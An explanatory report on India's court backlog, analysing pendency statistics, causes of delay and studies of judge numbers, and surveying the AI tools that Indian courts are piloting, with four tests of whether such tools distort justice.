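# Can AI reduce delay in overloaded courts without distorting justice?

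## What is a court backlog, and what would count as distorting justice?

A court backlog is the number of cases filed but not yet decided. Indian officials usually call it pendency. On 23 July 2026, India's law minister, Arjun Ram Meghwal, told the upper house of Parliament that the country's courts had 56.4 million (5.64 crore) cases pending, according to Telangana Today's *More than 5.64 Crore cases pending across Indian courts* (2026). That is about one case for every 26 people in India.

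Governments with queues like this are buying artificial intelligence (AI) to sort filings, schedule hearings, translate, transcribe, look up law and draft orders. They hope it will help judges finish more cases, but the worry is that judges will handle those cases badly.

Meghwal took his total from the National Judicial Data Grid (NJDG), a public database that the courts fill from their own records. The former Chief Justice D.Y. Chandrachud quoted it four months later in a speech on 28 November, according to Jagran's Hindi report *एआई को सौंपें कोर्ट के 'नीरस' काम*. By then it was probably too low. The figures that the Ministry of Law and Justice (2025) gave Parliament for 28 July 2025 add up to 5.31 crore cases, and the end-of-December figures in IANS's *Over 4.76 crore court cases pending across India* add up to 5.41 crore. So the backlog grew by about 10 lakh cases (a lakh is 100,000)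 in those five months, and by about 23 lakh in the next seven, when it reached Meghwal's total. At that pace it would have passed 5.7 crore by mid-November, when Mohanty (2026), in *7,300 district judiciary posts vacant, 5.8 crore cases pending across India*, put it above 5.8 crore. Mohanty's number is plausible but unsourced, and Meghwal's is the last total with a traceable origin.

Indian courts form three tiers. District and subordinate courts hold the trials, and in late July they had 4.98 crore pending cases, according to Thyagarajan's *26 cases pending in Supreme Court for 30+ years*. The 25 High Courts, which mostly hear appeals and challenges to government action, had 63.76 lakh, and the Supreme Court had 95,936. Because nearly nine in ten pending cases are in the trial courts, a tool that helps only the Supreme Court could barely reduce the national total.

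The High Courts, though, had more than 80,000 cases over 30 years old, about as many as all the district courts together. Two-thirds of those High Court cases were in the Allahabad High Court.

### One case from filing to judgment

In an invented but ordinary dispute, a cloth supplier sues a tailor in the district court for 3 lakh rupees that she says the tailor owes her.

Her lawyer files a written claim with the unpaid invoices attached. A clerk in the court's registry checks it for defects, such as a missing signature or an unreadable page, and sends it back if there are any. Once the clerk registers the case, the court issues a summons, and a process server has to find the tailor and deliver it. If the tailor has moved, the court issues another summons and sets another date. If he receives the summons but doesn't appear, the judge can give a default judgment, meaning a judgment for the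 claimant because the defendant did not respond.

Suppose he does respond. Indian procedure gives him 30 days to file a defence, which the court can extend to 90. The judge then writes down the points the two sides disagree on. The evidence stage follows and is usually the slow part. Each witness gives a written statement and then faces questions from the other side's lawyer, so the witness, both lawyers, the judge and the file must all be in one room on the same day. If something is missing, the judge grants an adjournment, which moves the hearing to a later date without completing the step it was called for. After the evidence, the lawyers argue and the judge writes the judgment. The loser can still appeal, and the supplier may need a further proceeding to collect her money.

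Judges spend very little of this time working on the case. Chandrachud put the average load of a district judge at about 2,200 cases. The Orissa High Court, which runs the courts of the eastern state of Odisha, counts a working day as six hours. A judge who sits 240 days a year would therefore have 39 minutes a year for each case, including the time to write the judgment. The supplier's case might take six hours of a judge's time and still last many years, because nearly all of those years pass between hearings. An extreme example is the health worker in Jagran's *न्याय के लिए दशकों तक इंतजार कर रही जनता*, whose case was still waiting for a hearing after 22 years.

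The gaps have many causes, from absent lawyers to orders that halt a case. ThePrint's *‘Tareekh pe tareekh’ is not it* found that the NJDG listed reasons for delay in nearly 2 crore district cases.

### The arithmetic of a backlog

A disposal is the end of a court case, whether by judgment, settlement, withdrawal or dismissal. The clearance rate is the number of disposals in a period divided by the number of new filings. When it is below 100%, the backlog grows. Patna High Court's *Case Clearance Rate (C.C.R.) in District Courts of Bihar* (2025) reports that people filed 841,852 cases in the state's district courts in the first eleven months of 2025 and judges disposed of 755,712, a clearance rate of 89.77%. The backlog therefore grew by about 86,000 cases. In January and February 2026 the rate rose to 94.29%, according to Patna High Court's *Case Clearance Rate (C.C.R.) in District Courts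 of Bihar* (2026), so the backlog was still growing, but more slowly.

The clearance rate counts a speeding ticket and a murder trial as one case each, so a court can improve its rate by doing more of the easy ones. The mix of new filings also affects the rate. Orissa High Court's *Institution, Disposal, Pendency and Case Clearance Rate in the District Courts* (2026) reports that Odisha's district courts began January 2026 with 20,13,139 pending cases, received 49,369, disposed of 39,920 and ended the month with 20,22,588. That is a clearance rate of 80.86%, but 5,535 of the new filings were traffic cases from automatic cameras. Removing those from the filings raises the rate to about 91%.

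The government's account of the trend is hard to reconcile with the totals. Press Information Bureau's *The Digital Transformation of the Indian Judiciary* (2026) credits e-Courts, the national programme to computerise the courts, with a period in which courts were "consistently disposing of more cases than are filed each year". If that were true of the cases in the NJDG, the backlog would be falling, but it rose by about 33 lakh in the year to July 2026. Courts may be adding old cases that were missing from the database, which would explain part of the discrepancy, but the Bureau does not reconcile the figures.

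How long does a new case wait? When a queue is stable, meaning that filings and disposals roughly match, there is a simple rule:

average wait in years ≈ pending cases ÷ cases decided per year

This is a form of Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961. At Odisha's January pace, the average wait would be a little over four years. This estimate is rough because Odisha's queue is growing and because an average over traffic tickets and land disputes describes neither. A court can also lower its average by hearing short cases first, which makes people with long cases wait longer.

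Suppose a court has 10,000 pending cases, receives 2,000 new ones a year and decides 1,900. Its clearance rate is 95%, but its backlog grows by 100 cases a year. The court then installs software that raises decisions by 10%, to 2,090 a year. The backlog now shrinks by 90 cases a year, and at that rate it would take about 111 years to clear.

| Filed per year | Decided per year | Change in backlog per year | Time to clear 10,000 cases |
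|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,900 | +100 | never |
| 2,000 | 2,090 | −90 | about 111 years |
| 2,100 | 2,090 | +10 | never |
| 2,000 | 3,000 | −1,000 | 10 years |

The 10% gain is still worth having because it turns a growing queue into a shrinking one and, by the rule above, takes about half a year off a wait of a little over five years. But a 5% rise in filings would cancel that gain. Clearing the backlog in ten years would take 58% more decisions. A tool that saves a judge an hour produces no extra decisions unless another case is ready for that hour. Governance Now's *More judges will not fix courts without better court work practices* (2026) similarly argues that hiring more judges will not reduce delay while scheduling, file movement and adjournments stay as they are.

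### The kinds of AI that courts use

"AI" covers several quite different technologies here, and they go wrong in different ways.

Optical character recognition, or text recognition, turns a scanned page into text that a computer can search. Speech recognition turns spoken words into text, so that a judge can dictate an order or a court can keep a written record of testimony. A classifier is trained on examples that people have labelled, and it puts items into categories such as "urgent" or "missing a signature". Courts can use one for triage, which means sorting incoming cases before a judge sees them. A translation model turns text in one language into another. Mistakes by these tools tend to be local, such as a wrong digit in a date, a petition in the wrong pile, or a "not" omitted in translation from Hindi to English. Local mistakes can still do harm, since a missing "not" can reverse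 the meaning of an order.

A large language model (LLM) is a system that learns from huge amounts of text and can summarise, translate, answer questions and draft. Its characteristic failure is hallucination, which means presenting something as fact when it has no source. In law this is often an invented precedent with a convincing case name and citation. Chandrachud mentioned in his speech a trial court in Andhra Pradesh where such citations had turned up. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the software first searches a collection of real documents, such as past judgments, and the LLM answers from the results. This makes invented cases less likely, but the LLM can still misread a real one.

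According to the Press Information Bureau, India is already piloting most of these technologies, including dictation and translation software, a research assistant for judges and a tool that flags defects in new petitions.

Whether an error does damage depends on whether the person who receives it checks it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion that one's own check would have shown to be wrong. A judge who reads every cited case will catch an invented one, but governments are buying the software for judges who have 39 minutes a year for each case, and so have strong reason not to read them all.

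### Four tests of distortion

Distortion, as the word is used here, is a change for the worse in the justice a court delivers that comes from the method used to save time. Judges made mistakes before they had software, so the right comparison is with the same court without the tool, rather than with a perfect one. Four questions cover most of what can go wrong:

1. Are outcomes as accurate as they were?
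2. Does the court treat like cases alike?
3. Does each party still get a hearing?
4. Does the judge still decide?

Accuracy means getting the facts and the law right. It is hard to measure because most cases have no known correct answer to check the decision against. Researchers can count how often higher courts reverse decisions, but only people with money and patience appeal, so a run of bad judgments in small debt cases might not appear in the appeal figures.

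Equal treatment means that two people with the same claim and the same evidence should get the same result after about the same wait. A classifier trained on past bail orders can learn the prejudice in them. Speech recognition that is less accurate for a regional accent leaves witnesses who have that accent with a worse record of what they told the court. An uncontested divorce should move faster than a contested one, but a difference in speed is unfair when it has nothing to do with the case.

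To get a hearing, a party has to know about the case, understand it, be able to answer, and have the judge consider the answer. Efficiency figures are least useful for detecting failures here. If the tailor never receives his summons and the supplier wins by default, the court closes the case quickly and its clearance rate rises. Language matters too, because some litigants will have only a translation to read, and Chandrachud compared a translation that no human has checked to a rumour about the judgment.

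Chandrachud held that a human being must make every decision and sign it. That is necessary, but a signature is weak evidence that the judge made the decision. By a stricter test, the judge did not decide the case if he or she would also have signed the opposite result had the software drafted it.

### Delay fails the same tests

Keeping the present queue also risks distorting justice. President Droupadi Murmu called timely delivery an essential part of the concept of justice, in a speech reported in The New Indian Express's *Huge number of pending cases remains major challenge for justice delivery system* (2026), and the four tests show why. Witnesses forget or die, so a late judgment is more likely to be wrong, and a claimant who gives up in the seventh year has not had a hearing.

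The clearest evidence comes from prisons. At the end of 2024, India held 371,440 prisoners whose cases no court had yet decided, 72.6% of its prison population, according to an analysis of official data by the news site IndiaSpend, republished by The News Minute. Court delay is only part of the reason. About a third had been held for three months or less, and the analysis also blames indiscriminate arrests and bail conditions that poor people cannot meet. But nearly 30,000, about 8%, had waited more than three years, including more than 9,000 who had waited over five. Those who are acquitted do not get that time back, and those who wait longer than their likely sentence are in effect punished without a judge having decided the punishment.

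The burden also falls unevenly. Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, the official names for groups at the bottom of India's social order, made up 31.3% of untried prisoners, against about 25% of the population in the 2011 census. Muslims made up 18.8%, against about 14%. Policing probably accounts for much of this disparity, and a slow court then prolongs any unfairness that began with the arrest.

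Indian law offers a partial remedy by allowing prisoners awaiting trial to qualify for release on bail once they have served half the maximum sentence for the alleged offence, or a third if it is their first, with exceptions for the gravest charges. A computer can easily compare the time served with the maximum sentence, using the date of arrest and the charge, and officials already use a national prisons database to look for people whose cases are due for review. In 2024 they found 968 who qualified, and prisons released 627, according to Daily Excelsior's *India's prisons reach 112.7 pc occupancy in 2024*. The junior home minister told Parliament that the states had reported no specific reasons for the delay in releasing the other 341.

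## What makes cases slow in overloaded courts?

Indian courts record reasons for delay in at least some cases, and the National Judicial Data Grid (NJDG) publishes the totals. By 25 September 2025, court staff had marked 6.2 million district cases as delayed because a lawyer was unavailable, according to JurisHour's *Counsel Unavailability Tops Causes of Delay in Lower Courts*. They attributed delay to an absconding accused in 3.5 million cases, a missing witness in nearly 2.7 million, a stay (an order that halts a case) in nearly 2.3 million, and a missing document in 1.4 million.

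The district courts had 4.80 crore pending cases on 1 December 2025, according to Millennium Post's *District, sub-ordinate courts*. JurisHour gives 1.77 crore as the whole backlog of the lower courts, but that is evidently the number of cases with a recorded reason for delay. So about 37% of pending cases had a recorded reason, leaving about 3 crore without one.

### How the reasons get into the database

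*Delay Reasons*, a manual for the software in which courts keep their case records, explains how court staff record why a case is delayed. The software counts a case as delayed once it has been pending for more than two years, which partly explains why newer cases have no reason recorded. A staff member opens one case or a batch of cases and picks from about 15 reasons that the Supreme Court drew up. Most reasons require a further detail, such as the date of a stay or the name of the missing accused.

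The NJDG's 15 reasons for delay omit vacant posts, judges on leave and daily lists too long to finish, so it does not show a shortage of judges as a cause of delay. It also has no entry for a civil defendant whom the process server has failed to find at the start of a case. The entry "counsel not available" covers very different problems. The software records which side's lawyer was missing, but the explanation goes into a free-text box, so the totals do not distinguish a lawyer who had two hearings at the same hour from one who was stalling for a client. The entry also covers prosecutors, whose shortage the Delhi High Court has called a "perennial problem" that severely affects criminal trials (Chatterjee, *Delhi High Court says shortage of prosecutors severely impacting criminal trials*).

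Entries also become outdated. When a higher court lifts a stay, the case still counts as stayed until someone ticks a box to close the delay. Some entries are wrong. The manual reserves "absconding accused" for criminal cases, yet ThePrint found 186 civil suits under that heading in September 2024. That number is tiny compared with 38 lakh, but it suggests that the software lets people choose a reason that cannot apply.

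Changes in these counts over time are another reason to treat them with caution. In September 2024, 66.6 lakh cases were marked for an absent lawyer, 29.2 lakh for witnesses and 24.6 lakh for stays, according to Bar and Bench's *Over 66 lakh cases in district courts delayed*. A year later each count was 7% to 9% lower, although the backlog had grown. Lawyers, witnesses and higher courts are unlikely to have all improved by about the same proportion. Staff were probably recording fewer reasons, since the share of pending cases with a recorded reason fell from about 43% to 37%. The Pioneer's *CJI* reports that Chandrachud, then Chief Justice, warned in December 2022 that the true number of cases without a lawyer might be much higher or lower than the 63 lakh then on record, because some courts had not sent their data.

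The ranking also changes from place to place. In Delhi, absent lawyers accounted for about 3.3 lakh cases and absconding accused for 26,000, according to Millennium Post's *Over 15.8 lakh cases pending in trial courts*. In Gujarat, absconding accused came first, with 1.78 lakh cases, according to Gujarat Samachar's *Gujarat courts have 17 lakh pending cases* (2025). Some of that difference may come from how staff fill in the form. Still, a ministry that chooses a tool based on the national ranking could pick the wrong one for a particular state.

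### Waiting for people to turn up

Reading the orders in individual cases shows more clearly where the time goes. Mohapatra, Raman and Thomas (2025), in *Get them to the court on time*, drew a random sample of 200 finished cases filed between 2018 and 2022 in district courts in seven states and territories, and could follow 147 of them from start to end. Of these, 77 were about bounced cheques, a criminal matter in India, and 70 were compensation claims after road accidents.

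In the cheque cases, it took 12 months to get both sides before the judge and another 3.5 months to complete the trial. In the accident cases, these stages took 9.5 months and 4 months. Many cases ended before trial, including 71% of the cheque cases and 54% of the accident cases. The NJDG's record of stages fits this pattern. According to Mohapatra and colleagues, 72% of pending district cases had not reached trial, including 48% at the stage where the parties are supposed to appear, 14% waiting for a summons to be served and 10% waiting for a warrant to be served.

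The sample is small and leans towards quick cases, because it includes only cases filed in 2018 or later that had already ended. Murder trials and land disputes, which have many witnesses, may well spend far longer at trial. The pandemic also reduced the courts' capacity in the middle of the period. But in two very common kinds of case, getting the other side to court took about two to three times as long as everything that followed.

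Absent lawyers come first in the NJDG's list of reasons for delay, which seems to contradict this only because the list and the record of stages cover different sets of cases. Staff enter reasons mainly for cases more than two years old, whereas the record of stages covers every pending case. A case that has lasted two years has often got past the first summons and been delayed by something else.

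Sometimes cases are delayed because a state official fails to appear in court. *Investigating Officer Failed To Appear Before Trial Court Over 20 Times* (Thapliyal, 2026) describes a case that the Delhi High Court dealt with in August 2026, in which the investigating police officer had missed the trial more than 20 times while the accused spent six years in jail. Courtroom software would not have made the officer attend. The High Court told Delhi's police commissioner to make officers aware of their duty to cooperate with trials.

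Courts add to delays by neglecting the cases that have waited longest. According to ThePrint, the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, a Delhi research organisation, reported in 2023 that judges schedule hearings for repeatedly delayed cases less and less often over the years, until the cases effectively vanish from the calendar. The centre blamed parties who cannot move a case forward or who gain from keeping it pending, and courts that do nothing in either situation.

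### Do fast courts have more judges?

Another way to find out what slows courts down is to compare fast ones with slow ones. Researchers did this in a study of decision times in 1,775 Indian courts from 2010 to 2018. Some were district and sessions courts, the highest trial courts in each district, and the others were the courts of chief magistrates, who hear less serious criminal cases. The researchers calculated each court's median decision time, the number of days within which half of its decided cases had ended. The median for the whole set was 190 days. They then compared the 15 fastest courts, with medians of five to eight days, with the 15 slowest, with medians of roughly 1,110 to 1,600 days.

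The two groups had similar numbers of judges, between 2 and 21 in the fast courts and between 3 and 19 in the slow ones. The researchers checked this with a permutation test, reshuffling the courts between the two groups many times to see how often chance alone produced a gap as large as the real one. They found no significant difference in the number of judges, the days those judges worked or the length of their postings. Judges in the fast courts had more cases each. The wait for a first hearing did differ, averaging under 100 days in the fast courts, with a median above 800 days in the slow ones. The researchers concluded that a court's administration matters more than how many judges it has, and suggested that extra judges might lead the existing ones to work less hard.

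That is a lot to conclude from 30 courts taken from the two ends of a list of 1,775. The two groups also do different work. All 15 slow courts were magistrates' courts, while all but one of the fast courts were other kinds, mostly district and sessions courts. In the fast group, the median criminal case in 2018 lasted two days. A robbery trial takes longer than that, so many of these "cases" were probably bail applications and other short requests, which e-Courts can record as separate entries. The researchers did compare broad categories and found that criminal cases dominated both groups, but that category includes both bail applications and murder trials.

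The finding about first hearings is weaker than it looks, because the wait for a first hearing is part of the total time. A court that finishes half its cases within a week must have held first hearings in those cases within that week. Some of the 800-day gaps may also come from poor records, since the public e-Courts website opened only in late 2014 and courts may never have entered their earlier hearings. One of the slow courts had a recorded caseload of 81, which is small for an overloaded court and suggests that much of its work is missing from the data.

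In over half of the slow courts' entries, the case was waiting for something or for someone to appear, compared with 8% in the fast courts. Giving judges more time would do little to speed up these cases.

### What happens when a court gains a judge?

Rao (2022), in *Frontline Courts As State Capacity*, instead followed the same courts over time, using 6 million case records from 195 district courts, also from 2010 to 2018. Rao counted each court's judges in each year by checking which judges' posts showed any activity. Courts had 18 posts on average, and 23% of them were vacant.

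Rao compared courts in the years around the gain or loss of a judge with courts in the same state that had no such change at the time. Comparing courts that have many judges with courts that have few could mislead, because governments may send extra judges to the courts with the worst backlogs. Courts with more judges could then have longer delays even if every judge helped. In the courts Rao studied, a district judge stays for two or three years, and then a High Court committee assigns the next posting by seniority from a short list of the judge's preferences, never in the judge's home district. Retirements and slow recruitment add further gaps. The year in which a court gains or loses a judge therefore has little to do with how that court is doing.

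Courts that gained judges typically went from 15 to about 17, and the share of their workload that they resolved each year rose from 12.6% to about 14.6%. The average court had a workload of about 20,000 cases, so the increase amounts to about 400 more cases resolved a year, or about 200 for each added judge. Courts that lost judges resolved fewer cases.

One weakness is that the number of judges may already have been drifting upwards before a gain, which shouldn't happen if the timing is as good as random. No single earlier year stood out, but a joint test of those years gave a borderline p-value of 0.05. Rao reasonably replies that the number of judges then jumps abruptly, which a gradual drift would not produce, and that there is no sign of drift before losses. Rao (2023) adds in a later summary, *Improving frontline courts in India spurred local economic development*, that the timing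 was unrelated to local economic and political change.

A court that resolves 12.6% of its 20,000 cases in a year resolves about 2,500, or about 170 for each of its 15 judges. A new judge added 200, which is at least as many as each existing judge was resolving. If nearly every case had been waiting for a witness or a police officer, the new judge would have had little to decide. Many cases in these courts must therefore have been ready, or nearly ready, and waiting for a judge.

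This finding is mostly consistent with the comparison of fast and slow courts. An extra judge can speed up every court even if the number of judges accounts for little of the difference between a court that takes a week and one that takes four years. The kind of case, the wait for parties to appear and other factors vary far more than the number of judges does. Rao also counted decisions rather than how long each case took, and even after a gain a court left about 85% of its workload unresolved at the end of the year. The new judges may have decided the cases that were ready and left the stuck ones unresolved.

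The two studies do conflict over whether existing judges work less when new ones arrive, since a court whose judges did so would not have gained 200 decisions per judge. Rao's study is the better evidence here because its design addresses why some courts have more judges. But it covers only district and sessions courts, so the effect of an extra magistrate is less certain.

### How many judges are missing?

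The Ministry of Law and Justice's *Vacancies in High Courts and Subordinate Judiciary* (2025) reported 4,855 vacancies among 25,886 posts in the district and subordinate courts as of 27 November 2025, just under 19%. The number had barely fallen by 5 February 2026, to 4,848, according to Governance Now. But in November 2026 Mohanty put it above 7,300, in an article whose introduction gave the figure as "more than 2,000".

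Much of the difference between the two larger figures may come from Maharashtra. Naik, in *A decade of judicial vacancies*, reports that the state raised its approved posts from 2,442 to 5,471 in a single year, probably to follow a committee's advice to have 30 judges per million people. If the ministry's total leaves out those 3,029 new posts, adding them would bring the vacancies to about 7,900, or 27%. That is within Naik's range of 20% to 29% for the past decade and fairly close to Mohanty's count. A vacancy rate can mean little on its own, since Maharashtra's rose steeply without any court losing a judge.

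India's High Courts had 295 vacancies on 1 November 2026 (Bansal, 2026, *India's High Courts Need More Judges*). A retired High Court judge told Mohanty that officials start filling a post only after its holder retires, though they know the retirement date years ahead. The judge said that getting all the required approvals then takes between one and nearly three years.

The number of judges in India has grown much more slowly than the backlog. India had 20,573 judges in 2019 and 21,841 in 2025, according to Business Standard's *Datanomics* (2026), an increase of 6%. Over the same years, the number of judges per million pending cases fell from 555 to 403, which implies that the backlog grew by about 46%.

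At Rao's rate, filling all 4,855 district vacancies would produce about 9.7 lakh more decisions a year, less than a third of the 33 lakh cases added to the backlog in the year to July 2026. The number of extra decisions would probably be higher, because many of the vacant posts are for magistrates, who hear smaller cases and can decide more of them. New judges are still a good investment, and spending on court software has to compete with that investment. Rao conservatively estimates that each new judge brings in more than three times their cost in tax revenue, because banks recover money tied up in lawsuits and lend it to local firms.

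### When does a saved hour shorten the wait?

A bottleneck is the step that limits how fast the whole process can go, so speeding up any other step makes little difference to the total time. Suppose two courts each have 1,000 pending cases and one judge with 1,000 hours a year to spend on them, and each case needs five of those hours.

In the first court, every case is ready. The judge decides 200 a year, so the average wait is about five years. Software that drafts routine orders cuts the time per case to four and a half hours, so the judge decides 222 a year and the wait falls to four and a half years for everyone in the queue.

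In the second court, every case needs a report from a forensic laboratory that completes 100 a year, so the judge can decide only 100 cases a year and spends much of the remaining time on hearings that end in adjournment. The average wait is ten years. The same software saves the judge 50 hours a year but doesn't shorten the wait. If the laboratory hired an assistant and completed 110 reports a year, the wait would fall to about nine years.

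Real courts contain both kinds of case. Rao's results suggest that district courts have enough ready cases for extra judge time to help. If software saved 15 judges a tenth of their working time, that would be like adding one and a half judges. Based on Rao's results, this would add roughly 300 decisions a year in a court with a workload of 20,000. That estimate is optimistic because saved time doesn't add the courtroom and staff that come with a new judge.

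Saving court time can also help a stalled case a little. Suppose the cloth supplier's main witness misses four hearings, and the court's calendar is so full that each new date is three months away. The absences delay the supplier's case by a year. If the court had a tenth more room in its calendar and could offer each new date a tenth sooner, the delay would be about five weeks shorter. If the witness had come the first time, the supplier would have avoided the whole year's delay.

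Extra hours go to the cases that are ready, which may also be unfair, because a party who can pay a reliable lawyer and bring witnesses to court is more likely to have a ready case. A court could dispose of more cases this way while people with old, stuck cases waited as long as before, or longer if judges stopped listing them.

A shortage of support staff can also delay cases. A magistrate in Delhi who had taken more than six months to deliver an order explained that the court had one stenographer and over 4,500 pending cases, according to Srivastava, in *Delhi High Court seeks explanation from magistrate for six-month delay*. If typing held up the order, dictation software could have helped directly, and far more cheaply than another judge.

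The table below pairs the main causes of delay with the AI uses that could plausibly address them. Several of the remedies are ordinary software, such as a link between two databases. Others depend on better scheduling, and researchers have run an experiment in Kenya on one way to reduce adjournments. The counts are the NJDG's for September 2025 and have the weaknesses described above.

| Cause of delay | Cases marked | AI use that could reach it | What would still hold up the case |
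|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer absent | 62 lakh | Scheduling that avoids clashes between a lawyer's hearings | A lawyer who wants delay, or a shortage of prosecutors |
| Accused absconding | 35 lakh | None; a database link could show that the person is already in prison | The police have to find the person |
| Witness absent | 27 lakh | Scheduling that predicts which hearings will fail, with reminders | Witnesses who are afraid, have moved or cannot afford the trip |
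| Stay by a court | 23 lakh | None; a database link could flag stays that have ended | A judge has to lift the stay |
| Document or report missing | 14 lakh | Screening that finds gaps when a party files | A slow laboratory or government office |
| Summons not served | No such category for a new civil case | None; electronic delivery is ordinary software | A wrong address, or a defendant who avoids service |
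| Police officer fails to appear | No separate category | None beyond reminders | The officer's superiors have to enforce attendance |
| Old case no longer listed | No such category | Triage that brings neglected cases to the judge's attention | The judge has to make room for them |
| Too few judges | No such category | Research and drafting tools that save judges' hours | Governments and High Courts have to fill the posts |
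| Too few stenographers | No such category | Speech recognition for orders and testimony | Someone has to check the text |

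## What AI have Indian courts installed, and has it been tested?

India's government and Supreme Court have built several AI tools for the courts. Most were still being tested in the second half of 2026, and the law ministry's statements about them that year included no figure for how much sooner cases end.

### Three phases, mostly of computers and scanning

The tools are part of e-Courts, which began in 2007. Phase I had a budget of Rs 935 crore and put computers and basic networks into more than 14,000 courts by 2015. Phase II, which lasted until 2023, raised the number of computerised courts to 18,735 and added the NJDG, online filing and help desks for people without internet access. The government spent about Rs 639 crore of Phase I's budget and nearly all of Phase II's Rs 1,670 crore, according to Menon's *eCourts Mission Mode Project*. Phase III runs from 2023 to 2027 and has a budget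 of Rs 7,210 crore, nearly three times the first two budgets combined.

Of that, Rs 53.57 crore is for "future technological advancements", which covers blockchain as well as AI. This is about 0.7% of the total, or roughly Rs 28,600 for each computerised court over the whole phase. Training people to use information technology, including AI, gets nearly four times as much, Rs 208.52 crore, according to the Ministry of Law and Justice's *AI in Legal System* (2025). AI's actual share is probably somewhat higher than 0.7%, because the tools also need computers, cloud storage and scanned files that are funded elsewhere in the budget.

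The project plan, *Digital Courts Detailed Project Report e-Courts Project Phase III* by the e-Committee, Supreme Court of India, estimates that digitising some 3,100 crore pages will cost about Rs 2,677 crore over five years, fifty times the AI allocation. By August 2026, three years into the four-year phase, courts had scanned 753 crore pages, just under a quarter of the planned number, according to the Press Information Bureau. High Courts had done 37% of the scanning by the end of 2025, according to figures in Thyagarajan's *Over 637 crore pages of court records digitised under e-Courts project*. They have only about 11% of pending cases. The rest of the money goes on items such as new computers, video links to prisons and hospitals, more help desks and solar panels.

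It makes sense to spend heavily on this groundwork, since software cannot read a file that exists only on paper. States differ widely in how much of it they still need. *e-Committee Newsletter, April 2026* (e-Committee, Supreme Court of India, 2026) reports that Kerala's courts received 95% of their new cases electronically that month, while Delhi's received 44%. In Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state, the share was less than 1% (2,161 of 265,107). A tool that checks electronic filings could check almost none of the new cases there until lawyers stop filing on paper.

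### The tools and their status

India's law minister, Meghwal, told the lower house of Parliament on 31 July 2026 that the research assistant LegRAA and the case-management system Digital Courts 2.1 were in pilot testing, according to IANS's *AI Tool for Judges Undergoes Pilot Tests* (2026). The latest status for SUPACE, an older research tool, comes from the Press Information Bureau's *From Digitisation to Intelligence* (February 2026). The National Informatics Centre (NIC), the government's software agency, built several of the tools in the table.

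| Tool | Purpose | Builder | Where | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUPACE | Finds precedents and sets out the facts of a case | Supreme Court project | No court uses it regularly | Experimental (February 2026) |
| SUVAS | Translates judgments from English | Supreme Court, with NIC | Supreme Court | In use (February 2026), though an August list calls judgment translation a pilot |
| LegRAA | Helps judges research law and analyse documents | NIC | Courts not named | Pilot (August 2026) |
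| Digital Courts 2.1 | Gives judges case files, notes and drafting tools on one screen | NIC | Some judges in every state | Pilot (August 2026) |
| ASR-SHRUTI | Turns a judge's dictation into text | Part of Digital Courts 2.1 | As above | Pilot (August 2026) |
| PANINI | Translates orders | Part of Digital Courts 2.1 | As above | Pilot (August 2026) |
| Filing-defect checker | Flags defects in electronic petitions | Supreme Court registry and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras | Supreme Court | Pilot with 200 advocates (August 2026) |
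| Adalat AI | Turns witnesses' testimony into text | Organisation of the same name | Kerala's district courts | Required since November 2025 |

The Supreme Court also uses speech recognition to publish transcripts of arguments before its largest benches. It had no plans for software that predicts how a case will end, according to the Ministry of Law and Justice's *Use of AI in Supreme Court Case Management* (2025).

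The AI projects described as pilots are in very different situations. A pilot normally ends with a decision to expand the tool or drop it, but some of these seem to have stalled. The defect checker was open to 200 advocates in March 2025 and to the same number 17 months later. In March 2025 the Ministry of Law and Justice said that SUPACE might go into use once the Supreme Court had bought the processors to run it. The ministry gave the same explanation that August, and the tool was still experimental in February 2026. The Press Information Bureau also lists judgment translation as a pilot, although it had produced more than 83,000 translations by March 2025.

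The government's August 2026 list does not include the scheduling software that the e-Committee had planned. The software would recommend hearing dates by comparing the calendars of judges, lawyers and witnesses, and the e-Committee expected it to reduce adjournments. Of the AI uses in the plan, it is the most likely to help with absent lawyers, the reason for delay that court staff record most often. The tools that officials did build mostly save time for judges and registry staff.

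### How Digital Courts 2.1 works

Digital Courts 2.1 is the tool most likely to affect an ordinary trial judge. According to the Supreme Court of India's *e-Committee Newsletter, November 2025*, a judge can view a case's history, the parties' filings, the police charge sheet and earlier orders, and can highlight passages or attach notes. To write an order, the judge picks a template, which fills in the case details, and dictates the rest in English or one of eight Indian languages. The software can then translate the order into 18 languages. The judge can also search past judgments within the system.

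The e-Committee claims that this "eliminates delays caused by manual workflows, stenographers, and translators" but gives no measurements. The claim is plausible for courts short of stenographers, but how much time dictation saves depends on how many mistakes the judge has to correct. Only the dictation and translation features are described as AI. The templates, notes and electronic files are ordinary software, so if judges with Digital Courts 2.1 turned out to be faster, the AI might not be the reason.

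It is also unclear how many judges use the system. By November 2025 it was running "in all states on a pilot basis", which could mean a handful of judges in each. By August 2026 only 474 courts had the hardware to work without paper, about 2.5% of those with computers. When Meghwal reviewed Phase III on 7 December 2026, he still listed putting Digital Courts 2.1 into use as work to be done, along with AI translation and transcription, according to Mohanty (2026), in *What remains to be done in eCourts Phase-III?*

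### Who decides what courts install

The Supreme Court's e-Committee, whose patron is the Chief Justice, sets policy for e-Courts. The law ministry's Department of Justice releases the money, and the 25 High Courts carry out the work in their own states. A separate AI Committee, chaired by a Supreme Court judge, oversees AI projects and reviews pilots before courts adopt them more widely. In June 2026 it published draft regulations on AI in courts, according to The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026).

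The ministry therefore pays for tools, and answers to Parliament for them, without deciding how judges use them. This is sensible, because the government is a party to many cases and should not control the software that judges work with. But it also means that AI use varies across the country, because High Courts can make their own decisions. Nirmal's *Artificial Intelligence, E-Justice, and Sustaining the Rule of Law* reports that the Kerala High Court ordered its district courts to use Adalat AI as the main way of recording testimony. That is probably the firmest commitment to AI by any Indian court, yet Adalat AI does not appear in the government's August list.

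### Counts of activity

In August 2025 a member of Parliament asked the Ministry of Law and Justice how courts were using AI to reduce the number of pending cases. The ministry listed the tools but did not say whether they had reduced that number or the time cases take.

The government does publish counts of activity, such as 753 crore pages scanned, 83,000 judgments translated and 4.18 crore hearings held by video. These counts show that people did the work, which matters for a public programme, but they are poor evidence about delay. Many of the scanned pages come from old records, including those of long-closed cases. Translating a Supreme Court judgment helps people read the law, but the case is over by then. The video figure is large only because it covers several years. In April 2026, courts heard about 4.3 lakh cases by video out of 1.46 crore listed, or 2.9%. A video hearing can also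 end in an adjournment, like any other hearing.

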